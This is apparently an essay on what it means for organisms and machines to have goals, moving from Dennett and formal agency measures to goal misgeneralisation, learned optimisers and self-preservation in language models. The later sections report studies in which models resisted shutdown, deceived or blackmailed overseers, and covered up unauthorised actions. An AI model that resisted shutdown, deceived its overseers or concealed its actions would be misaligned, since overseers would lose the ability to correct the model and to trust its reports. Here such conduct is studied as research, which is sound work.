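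In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball replies that their criticism is too broad. He agrees that anyone who says physiology and selection can't explain agency needs strong evidence for such a bold claim. Mossio and Bich don't make that claim about mechanisms. Every step in their account of a cell is ordinary chemistry, and they ask how the steps depend on one another.

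López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that the concept needs tests, and they propose a procedure for detecting closure. Applied to the bacterium's transporters, it would go like this:

1. State which behaviour the test is about, over what period, and where the system's boundary lies.
2. Separate lasting structures, such as the transporters, from the faster processes they channel.
3. Map what produces or repairs what, including anything that the experimenter supplies.
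4. Disable the transporters, with controls to rule out general damage to the cell, and see whether the behaviour changes as the map predicts.
5. See whether the cell replaces the transporters by itself.
6. Repeat the test with other boundaries and timescales.

They also propose numerical measures, such as how much of its own sensing and control machinery a system maintains. They present these as a first step rather than a finished experimental programme, so much of DiFrisco and Gawne's complaint will stand until biologists use the tests to discover something they would otherwise have missed.

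If the bacterium replaced its transporters, and its membrane failed whenever it couldn't replace them, that would be good evidence of closure, but it wouldn't settle whether bacteria have goals. Someone who thinks they have none could have predicted the same result, because the experiment tests whether the cell maintains itself, not Mossio and Bich's further premise that what it maintains is its goal.

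## Whether goals belong to the system or to its observer

Mossio and Bich think an organism's goal is a fact about how it is organised. Others have thought that goals depend partly on who is describing the system. Kant allowed only that we judge organisms as if they had purposes, and Maturana and Varela at first held that purposes belong to the observer's description. In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has goals if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour well.

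### The intentional stance

Dennett's proposal starts from three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed. For example, we can tell from an alarm clock's setting when it will ring, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act to get what it wants.

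Suppose we overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone with someone who is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour, and she asks for a bottle of wine. We can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying wine. Somebody who used only physics would have to follow a vast number of particles to make the same prediction, including those involved when the driver brakes to avoid a collision five miles away.

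According to Dennett, being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs and desires. This seems too broad, since a lectern behaves exactly as a rational agent would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. He replies that the stance is useless here, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and made up the beliefs and desires to match.

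A thermostat is harder to exclude, since the stance does predict when it will turn off the boiler. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests a stricter condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. A hungry animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. Talking about the animal's goal is worthwhile because it unites those cases. A simple thermostat does badly by this standard, because the bending of one metal strip explains everything it does.

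A further worry is that whether something has goals would depend on how clever the observer is. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone, as an engineer can predict a thermostat. They would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to us, so it might seem that from their point of view we had none. Dennett answers that the Martians would miss a real pattern in the world. They could predict each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, and the Martians would not see what all these movements have in common.

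### The realist reply

Realists about goals reply that predicting something does not create it. A hungry mouse was looking for food before anyone tried to predict where it would go. Dennett can accept this much, and can agree that the mouse would have been predictable even if nobody had predicted it. He writes that we are free to choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that the facts about its success or failure are "perfectly objective".

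But realists also think that something about the mouse, its goal, explains why the predictions succeed. Lightning shows why they might want this extra condition. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes mistakes a worse path for it, so you can protect a water pump by offering the lightning a more obvious path. The advice works, although nothing in a thundercloud seems to correspond to wanting anything. Dennett admits that some such descriptions are only metaphors, but he thinks sorting them all from the genuine ones would be an endless task.

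Daniel Dennett treats the difference between a thermostat and a system that really has beliefs as one of degree. A simple thermostat could also control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in it is specifically about heat. Suppose we give it eyes that recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to shop for fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs it could do and gives us more reason to say that it has beliefs about this room and its temperature.

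A realist could welcome this, since it depends on what is inside the device. The remaining disagreement is about cases where two interpretations of somebody's behaviour predict it equally well, and better than any others. Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which is right, while a realist thinks one of them could still be true.

### Dennett on original and derived purposes

Many philosophers think that machines, unlike people, have goals only because we give them some. They usually put this in terms of intentionality, which means being about something, as a map is about a place. According to Dennett's *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), John Searle, Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that human minds have original intentionality, while artefacts derive theirs from us. On this view, a chess computer derives its goal of winning from us.

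Dennett begins with a case he expects both sides to agree on. A drinks machine accepts American quarters. When a coin of the right size and weight goes in, the machine enters a state that means, roughly, "here is a quarter". If a metal slug puts it in the same state, it has made a mistake. Suppose somebody moves the machine to Panama, where it can't tell certain quarter-balboa coins from American quarters. If a drinks company there chose the machine to detect quarter-balboas, accepting one is correct and accepting an American quarter is a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

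Unlike the others, he thinks the same is true of people. He imagines someone who wants to experience the twenty-fifth century and arranges to sleep until 2401 in a capsule inside a giant robot. The robot has to find energy and keep out of danger for over 400 years without anyone to direct it, but its only reason for existing is to protect the sleeper. He concludes that our purposes are derived, like the robot's, because natural selection built us as survival machines for our genes.

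This is a good argument against the idea that human purposes, unlike those of machines, come from nowhere. But it doesn't show that our purposes belong to our genes. Parents who want their daughter to farm don't thereby make farming her goal, and genes can't want anything. If the argument is right, a chain of derived purposes can begin with something that has no mind.

The drinks machine also seems to differ from a mouse. What counted as an error for the machine changed because a company wanted something new from it, but poison doesn't become food for a mouse just because somebody wants it to.

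### Ten choices by a mouse

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by what it is trying to achieve, then ask which description makes the observed behaviour more probable. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola, so physics does better. But a mechanical description of the neural network that chose moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, would be an enormous list of numbers, much longer than "it wants to win at go".

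A small example shows how such a comparison works. A mouse chooses between left and right ten times, and the food is on the left five times and on the right five times. The mouse goes to the food nine times. Its one mistake is to turn right when the food is on the left, so it turns right six times. Suppose that a mouse that seeks food goes to the side without food 10% of the time, and that a mouse that simply turns right goes left 10% of the time.

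| Hypothesis | Choices that fit | Probability of these ten choices |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks food | 9 | 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.039 |
| Turns right | 6 | 0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.000053 |
| Chooses at random | – | 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 |

The statistical likelihood of "seeks food" is about 40 times that of random choice and 729 times that of "turns right". These ratios depend on the assumed error rate. Orseau and colleagues avoid choosing a rate by averaging over all rates from 0 to 100%. Doing the same here reduces the ratios to about 9 and 21.

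The calculation would give the same numbers for the same ten choices whether the mouse got its goal from natural selection, a trainer or, if it is a toy mouse, an engineer.

These choices also do not show that the mouse has a goal rather than a reflex. A device could follow the rule "turn towards the smell of food", and with the same error rate, that rule makes the choices exactly as probable as the goal "seek food" does. Orseau and colleagues think a thermostat is a borderline case for a similar reason. The rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature".

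They tried their method on a triangle that moved around a simple maze containing four coloured balloons. The agents they considered wanted to reach one of the balloons. The devices reacted only to what was in front of them and to their own last move. Starting from even odds, they got these results:

| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
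| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The roundabout journey still favours an agent because that balloon was hard to reach.

On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Describing it as a device predicted this path far better than describing it as an agent with a fixed goal, but describing it as an agent that could change its goal did far better still. Orseau and colleagues call the resulting probability subjective, since it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. Yet an observer who considered all three descriptions would find that one predicted the path much better than the others. Someone who never thought of a change of goal would have missed the best description.

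### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this approach considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does what something trying to stop the water would do, but the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They propose that agents are systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects.

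Changing the effects of a mouse's actions could show whether it has a goal or only a reflex. In one example, a mouse on ice sometimes slips in the opposite direction from the one it chose. If the ice became so bad that the mouse usually slipped this way, a mouse that wanted cheese, and had learned about the ice, would set off away from the cheese. A mouse with only a reflex would keep heading towards the smell and usually miss.

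The test can also separate ends from means. Suppose we make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

A thermostat fails the test because it would still switch the device on in a cold room if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

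If a nutrient became poisonous, *E. coli* might well keep swimming towards it, but natural selection would favour descendants that didn't. Bacteria and natural selection together would then seem to pass the test, although most biologists deny that evolution has goals.

Ashby's homeostat seems to pass the test even though Ashby chose what it would keep stable, so passing does not settle whose goal it is either.

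### Measuring how well a goal predicts

Instead of a yes-or-no answer, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, with whatever level of skill fits best, than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a mouse that goes to the food with probability *p* in a choice between two sides, the score per choice is

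ln 2 + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, one that finds the food 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always finds it scores 0.69. At 90%, the score is 0.368 per choice, or 3.68 over ten choices. Since *e*^3.68 is about 40, this is the same factor by which "seeks food" beat random choice in the earlier example.

The score measures how hard it would be to produce the agent's behaviour by accident, so a mouse that always avoids the food scores as high as one that always finds it. For the same reason, a perfect agent scores lower on an easier task. In a grid where an agent had to reach a goal area and avoid a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues found that the best possible behaviour scored 37.8 when the goal area was one square and 21.4 when it was two. A low score can therefore reflect an easy task rather than weak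 goal-directedness.

The result also depends on which goals we consider. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the highest possible score if we count performing those actions as its goal, which is the problem of the lectern again. If we leave out the system's actual goal, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of the evidence for goals, and warn that a system with a low score may still have them.

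### The criticism that goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think goal-directedness scores measure only how well a formal model fits a system. They are partly concerned with tests on language models, but most of their examples are about a mouse.

In some of these cases, nothing the mouse does makes any difference. If there is no cheese in the maze, searching for cheese looks just like wandering at random. If both directions lead to a black hole, a mouse that wants to reach the black hole also looks like a random one. These cases resemble Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect, and they interpret zero to mean only that its behaviour is no evidence either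 way. The cases would be serious objections only if the measure claimed to detect every goal.

The objection about how precisely to specify a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or relief from hunger, and its ten choices fit all of these goals equally well. We could rule out some of them by offering it bread, but there would always be narrower or broader ones that we hadn't tested. This suggests that no set of experiments will identify one exact goal, and perhaps the mouse doesn't have one. What the mouse wants still isn't a matter of opinion, because the result of the bread experiment wouldn't depend on who ran it.

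Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that animals respond to one another. If a mouse sees a rival walk away from the cheese, it has to judge whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To predict what the two mice will do, we have to model what each believes about the other, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal either. In one study, researchers trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. The researchers infer that goals have no unique signature inside such networks, because many different settings can achieve the same result. They acknowledge that the failure may be due to the kind of program they used. Testing the networks on both tasks would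 probably have distinguished them easily, so there was a difference that this method missed.

Rajcic and Søgaard anticipate the reply that such measures can be useful even if they rest on simplified ideas of goals and agents. They are open to this view, and ask researchers to state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions fit. Kenton and colleagues had already accepted that what counts as a decision or a goal in their method is "frame-dependent", meaning that it depends on which variables the observer includes. The two sides therefore disagree less than the title suggests. The observer chooses which goals to test for, but does not decide how well those goals predict what the system does.

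### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is a mathematical way of describing self-organising systems as if they pursued the states they expect to be in. *Carving teleology at its joints* (Beni and Friston, 2024) presents it as a method for interpreting such systems.

The theory defines the surprisal of an observation as −ln *p*, where *p* is the observation's probability according to the system's model of the world. Suppose that in a body's model, its temperature follows a bell curve centred on 37°C, with a standard deviation of half a degree. A reading of 35°C is then about 3,000 times less probable than one of 37°C, so its surprisal is 8 units higher. If the body keeps its surprisal low, it will stay close to 37°C. The expected temperature therefore acts as a set point, though the body need not consciously expect anything.

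Surprisal is often too hard to calculate, so the theory uses variational free energy, which is never lower than surprisal. Reducing free energy therefore limits surprisal. A system can reduce free energy by revising its beliefs to fit what it senses, or by acting to bring its sensations in line with them, as a cold person does by shivering.

The main objection is that this description fits too many things. A marble in a bowl spends most of its time at the bottom. If we model the bottom as the expected place, the marble reduces its surprisal whenever it rolls back there. Anything that lasts for a while is in some states more often than others, so we can always find something for it to "expect". As with the lectern, we would be choosing the expectation to match behaviour we already knew.

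Beni and Friston concede that the description also covers evolution and the weather, but deny that the weather has goals. They reserve goals in the full sense for systems that can model what would happen if they acted in different ways. Such a system can reduce the free energy it expects in the future as well as its present free energy, as a person does by taking a coat because it may snow later.

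This gives the right answer about the weather, but it means that the ability to compare possible actions, rather than the free energy principle, now explains the difference between having goals and lacking them. An observer still has to find out which systems have this ability. Beni and Friston write of systems that "(appear to) engage in planning as inference", but a system can appear to plan without doing so. The homeostat adapts when its actions have new effects, but only by trying settings at random, without any model of what they would do.

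## Where the goals of trained AI systems come from

People train a neural network by choosing a score and running a procedure that adjusts the network to raise it. Researchers then have to find out what the network pursues, if it pursues anything, because nobody builds a goal into it the way an engineer builds a target of 20 degrees into a thermostat.

The training objective, the learned goal and the user's instruction are easy to confuse. The training objective is the score used to train the network, the learned goal is the outcome the trained network pursues, and the instruction is what someone later asks it to do. For example, a company might train a chatbot to give replies that people rate highly, and a user might ask it to check an essay for mistakes. High ratings are the training objective, and finding the mistakes is the instruction. The learned goal could be to help the user, to please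 the user, or to do whatever the latest message asks. If the chatbot praises a bad essay, its learned goal may be to please the user.

### How a score shapes a network

A network's connections usually start with random strengths, so at first it does nothing useful. The training procedure runs the network on some training cases, scores the results and calculates how a slight change in each connection's strength would affect the score. It then adjusts each strength slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats these steps, often millions of times.

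A network's training score depends only on what it does in the training cases, so two networks that behave alike in all of them get the same score, however differently they would behave elsewhere. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In these mazes, going to doors and going to red things earn the same score. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the system might do either.

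A small calculation shows what can decide between them. A character in a game can move left or right. One signal is 1 if a coin lies to its right and −1 if the coin lies to its left. Another signal is always 2, because the end of the level is always to the right and is twice as easy to see. The network multiplies the first signal by *c* and the second by *r*, adds the results, and moves the character right if the total is positive and left if it is negative. Training adjusts *c* and *r* to bring the total close to 1 when the coin is on the right and −1 when it is on the left. If the coin is always on the right in training, any values for which *c* + 2*r* = 1 are perfect:

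| *c* | *r* | Total in training | Total if the coin is on the left | What the character then does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Goes left, to the coin |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | Goes right, away from the coin |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Goes right, away from the coin |

If both numbers start at 0 and training reduces the squared error, each step changes *r* twice as much as *c*, because the second signal is twice as strong. Training therefore ends at *c* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.4, and the character runs away from a coin on its left. These values score no better in training than *c* = 1 and *r* = 0. Training reached them because of the starting values and the strengths of the signals.

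If even a few training levels have the coin on the left, only *c* = 1 and *r* = 0 performs perfectly, and training will approach those values if it goes on long enough.

### Breeding, natural selection and engineering

Training an AI system resembles breeding animals, because a breeder also keeps the animals that meet a standard without knowing how they work inside. A shepherd who breeds collies wants the sheep in the pen, but a collie is driven to circle and gather moving animals, and some collies will do it to ducks or children. The comparison fails where the starting point and method differ. The shepherd starts with animals that already eat, flee and play, and can choose only among the puppies that are born. A network usually starts with random connections, and the training procedure calculates a useful change for each of them. Breeding is a better comparison for the later training of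 a chatbot, which starts from a network that has already learned a lot from human writing.

Hubinger and colleagues compare training with natural selection, which favours organisms that spread their genes but has produced people who mostly care about other things. They don't expect the analogy to survive "intense scrutiny". One difference is that nobody chose the standard natural selection applies. Another is that organisms have to survive long enough to leave descendants, so selection usually favours traits that keep them alive. A network doesn't score better just by continuing to exist. Training would favour self-preservation only if being stopped lowered the score in some training cases, or if a habit that raised the score also led to self-preservation.

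In ordinary engineering, somebody decides what each part is for. People design a network's architecture, the layout of its units and connections, but training sets the strengths of those connections. Ashby's homeostat is a closer comparison, because Ashby chose what it had to keep stable and the machine found the settings. However, the homeostat continued to correct itself whenever it went outside his limits, for as long as it ran. A trained network normally runs without the score used in training, so nothing corrects it if it pursues something other than what that score measured.

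### The hypothesis of learned optimisers

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that do well by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. They think most image-classifying networks aren't optimisers either. But training might produce a network that compares plans and chooses the best, because doing so earns a good score. They call such a network a "mesa-optimiser".

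If a trained network plans in this way, it plans toward its own internal objective, and it could do so skilfully when that objective conflicts with the training objective. Developers would then have two problems. The score might not capture what they want, and the network's objective might not match the score. In 2019 this was mostly an argument about what could happen, and Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions that would produce such networks were "very poorly understood".

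### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which a network keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The experiments used reinforcement learning, a training procedure that strengthens whichever of a network's actions lead to reward.

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any. Langosco and colleagues trained a network for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the network still steered the character past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

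They found similar results in other games:

| Game | In training | In the test | What the network did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | The cheese was always in the top right corner | The cheese could be anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | The goal was a yellow line | There was a yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests, with a reward only for opening chests | There were twice as many chests as keys | There were twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

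The network in the last game sometimes even tried to collect the keys shown in the corner of the screen, which only indicated the keys it already had. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn than opening chests because it happened more often, and in training it nearly always led to reward.

Reaching the coin is weak evidence that a network seeks it, because the coin is often on the network's path anyway. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard network reached the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent reached it in 55.50%. The standard network may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

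Langosco and colleagues also made the wall at the end passable to test whether the goal was to move right or to reach the wall. In all 114 cases where the character reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But another part of the same system, which estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and the coin had no clear effect on them. So a system can have parts tuned to different outcomes, and it may have no single learned goal.

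Changing the training levels changed the result, as in the small calculation. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of levels, the network became much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another paper on the same problem, reports that networks coped with coins anywhere in a level even when the coin's position in training varied only within the last fifth.

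Langosco and colleagues point out that these experiments don't show that the networks were optimisers in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. A network could run to the right and jump over obstacles without comparing plans.

### Planning inside a Sokoban network

Better evidence of internal search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban well. "Model-free" means nobody gave the network a separate model of the game for predicting the results of its moves.

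Bush and colleagues studied a network trained to push boxes onto targets. They trained simple programs called probes to read the network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The probes were far more accurate when they used the network's internal activity than when they used the board alone. Their predictions, drawn on the board, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when the first route was blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait five moves before acting, the routes became more accurate.

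A probe might pick up a pattern that the network never uses, so the researchers also altered the plans. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, and changed the network's internal activity to favour the long one. Depending on which layer they changed, the network walked the long way in 90% to 99% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar size made it take the long way at most 34% of the time on average.

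Nobody programmed this planning. It seems to have developed along with the ability to benefit from extra time. During training, versions of the network with clearer internal plans also solved more additional puzzles when given time to wait.

The planning that Bush and colleagues found in the Sokoban network comes close to what Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, although the evidence that the network evaluates its plans consists mostly of examples. Bush and colleagues did not find a separate internal objective that the plans serve. As far as anyone can tell, the plans were for solving the puzzle, which is what the training rewarded. The CoinRun agent did learn a wrong goal, but there is no clear evidence that it planned.

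### What language models pursue

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. Developers then train it further on conversations and scored tasks. Users also give it instructions. If the model seems to have a goal, the goal could come from any of these.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) claims that language models have coherent value systems that go beyond "simply parroting training biases". The paper elicits models' preferences between outcomes and calculates utilities, numbers that rank the outcomes in a way that fits the models' choices. This only works if the choices are reasonably consistent, since no such numbers exist for a model that always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The paper also examines how models trade one good thing off against another, how they value the future, and their attitudes to power and to being corrected.

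Consistent choices are evidence that a model isn't answering at random. But a model could rank outcomes consistently when asked and do nothing to bring about the one it ranks highest. Consistency also doesn't show where the preferences came from, since a novelist can give a character consistent preferences, and a model trained on novels might do the same. Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that behaviour fits many goals equally well also applies, because an apparent preference for saving lives could be a preference for sounding humane.

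In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise two further problems with relying on behaviour to identify a system's goals. A system may have a goal but lack the ability to achieve it. It may also behave as its developers want because doing so happens to serve a different goal. They therefore examined a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour.

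Arghal and colleagues instructed GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square on a grid that it could see in full as text. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. In grids with a key but no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned from text about games that keys mean progress, and that this competed with the instruction.

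Keys distracted this language model as they had the network in Langosco and colleagues' game, but probably for a different reason. That network had collected keys throughout its training because they led to reward, while the language model's behaviour may simply come from text about keys in its training data.

Arghal and colleagues used probes to reconstruct the model's internal picture of the grid, which was blurred but showed roughly where the goal and the model were. About 82.5% of the model's moves were the best ones according to this picture. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right according to the picture, so many of the mistakes seem to come from pursuing the goal with an inaccurate picture of the grid. The researchers could also correctly predict all of the next five moves 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% by guessing.

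This evidence is weaker than the Sokoban study's, because changing the model's internal activity in a single layer did not change its moves. Arghal and colleagues had to change all the layers at once. It is therefore still unclear whether the model uses the picture they decoded.

Unlike all these tests, which gave the model a goal, *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) let models choose their own. Five models and 175 people played a game in which the player picks one of six potions to brew and tries to find the right ingredients, with 144 free choices in all. People gradually explored and learned to make different potions, and they differed a lot from one another. Most models either kept repeating one recipe that worked or did surprisingly badly, and repeated runs of the same model were much alike. Asking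 models to act like the students in the original study helped only a little.

These models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the newest, but the result makes it less plausible that a language model's goals are just copies of human ones. A model trained on many different people's writing could have shown their variety, but these models mostly didn't.

### Self-preservation as a test case

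Self-preservation is a good test of where goals come from, because natural selection readily explains it in organisms, but machines have no such history. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Masumori and Ikegami had each language model control a character on a simulated grid. A character died when its energy reached zero. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1 and reproducing used 150. Energy sources were scattered over the grid and grew back over time. Each character could see a 5-by-5 area around it and send messages within a 7-by-7 area. The models received a description of the surroundings and the possible actions, but no instruction to survive.

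This design rules out an explicit instruction as the source of any survival behaviour, but not training, since the models were trained on many stories and games in which characters look for food and avoid death. Even a bare list of energy levels and actions looks like the rules of a game where the goal is to stay alive.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews tests by several organisations in which a model with a task to finish learned that it was about to be shut down or replaced. Some models interfered with the shutdown or deceived the people in charge. They usually did so less often when instructed to accept shutdown, but some still resisted. The situations were artificial and designed to provoke such behaviour, so the tests don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

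There are at least three possible explanations:

- **A by-product of pursuing a task.** Almost any task is easier to finish if the system keeps running. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed it.
- **Imitation of human text.** Models have read many stories in which an AI fights for its life, and they continue the story.
- **A goal formed in training.** Further training may have given the model a lasting tendency to protect itself.

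They predict different results if we change the test:

| Change | By-product of a task | Imitation | Lasting goal of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task no longer depends on the model staying on | Resistance stops | Resistance may continue if the scene still resembles a story | Resistance continues |
| The AI in the scene has a different name | No difference | Resistance may change | No difference |
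| The model first reads stories about well-behaved AIs | Little difference | Resistance falls | Little difference, unless the stories also change the goal |

Chin favours the first explanation, and denies that the tests show anything like an animal's drive to survive. Models resist less when told to accept shutdown, which fits the first explanation because obeying then becomes part of the task. But models from different companies behaved very differently in the same tests, so having a task can't be the whole explanation. Chin also reports that some models resisted more when told that they would never run again. This is hard to explain by the task alone, since a shutdown prevents the model from finishing it either way.

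*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence for imitation. It examines why Anthropic's Claude models had sometimes blackmailed people or done other harm in fictional dilemmas, including ones about being shut down. The paper's explanation is that the models' safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so in a situation unlike those, a model treated its instructions as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from text, probably including science fiction. In one test about sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

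Kutasov and colleagues rejected the idea that rewards in later training had caused the problem, partly because further reinforcement learning made the models behave better. But that training was aimed at making models harmless, so it doesn't test a suggestion from the research group Palisade, reported by Chin, that rewarding models for correct answers in mathematics and coding teaches them to get round obstacles. If so, a model may treat a shutdown as another obstacle, and its resistance would come from a learned habit that sometimes protects it rather than from a goal of survival.

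Imitation therefore seems to explain much of the behaviour in Claude models of that period, and the logic of the task probably explains why the behaviour depends so much on instructions. There is little evidence of a lasting goal of survival, since behaviour driven by such a goal should depend less on names and wording. The three explanations can also work together, for instance if stories suggest a way of resisting and an unfinished task makes it useful.

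### How far developers can shape a goal

Kutasov and colleagues also show that developers can change these tendencies on purpose, and that the method matters a great deal. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of fictional dilemma.

| Training examples | Amount | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI resists temptations very like those in the tests | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
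| The same, with the AI also discussing its values and reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| The AI advises people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice examples worked surprisingly well, given that the AI itself had no decision to make in them. Training on examples close to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate, broader checks. This is the same problem as in CoinRun. A good score on cases like those in training could come from either a general change in character or a narrow habit, so telling them apart requires a test unlike the training.

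In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. But models trained this way gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they think. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the models had not fully adopted Claude's character.

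The improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training was itself aimed at making models harmless. Training on other tasks might erode them. In a report on AI agents that do alignment research, Anthropic says that it did not check whether the improvements in that project would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Jack Lindsey, who works on understanding the insides of Anthropic's models, is more pessimistic about what such training has achieved. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other systems have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so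 developers can learn less about what a model is trying to do by reading what it writes.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues show that some training carries over to very different situations, and Lindsey argues that much of it doesn't. Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 paper on learned optimisers, takes a similarly mixed view. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he judged most language models of the time "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

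### What "nobody specified it" means

People can influence a trained system's goals without specifying them. In CoinRun, for example, the score rewarded only getting the coin, but a network learned to run to the right. The people who trained it decided where the coin would be, and moving it in 2% of levels would have changed what the network learned. They also chose the architecture and the training procedure, which help determine which of several equally good solutions the network learns.

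The coin is at the right-hand end of every CoinRun level by default. Langosco and colleagues knew this, and moved the coin in the test to show that a network could have learned the wrong goal. Someone who ran the same training without noticing where the coin was would have got the same network. So whether anyone specified a goal depends on what people intended, and we can't discover it by examining the network.

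Even when nobody specified a network's goal, its training followed an outside plan. The training procedure is a plan for improving a score, even if it doesn't specify the behaviour that results. Someone may also still be responsible for that behaviour. A developer who knows about CoinRun and still puts every coin in the same place can foresee what may happen.

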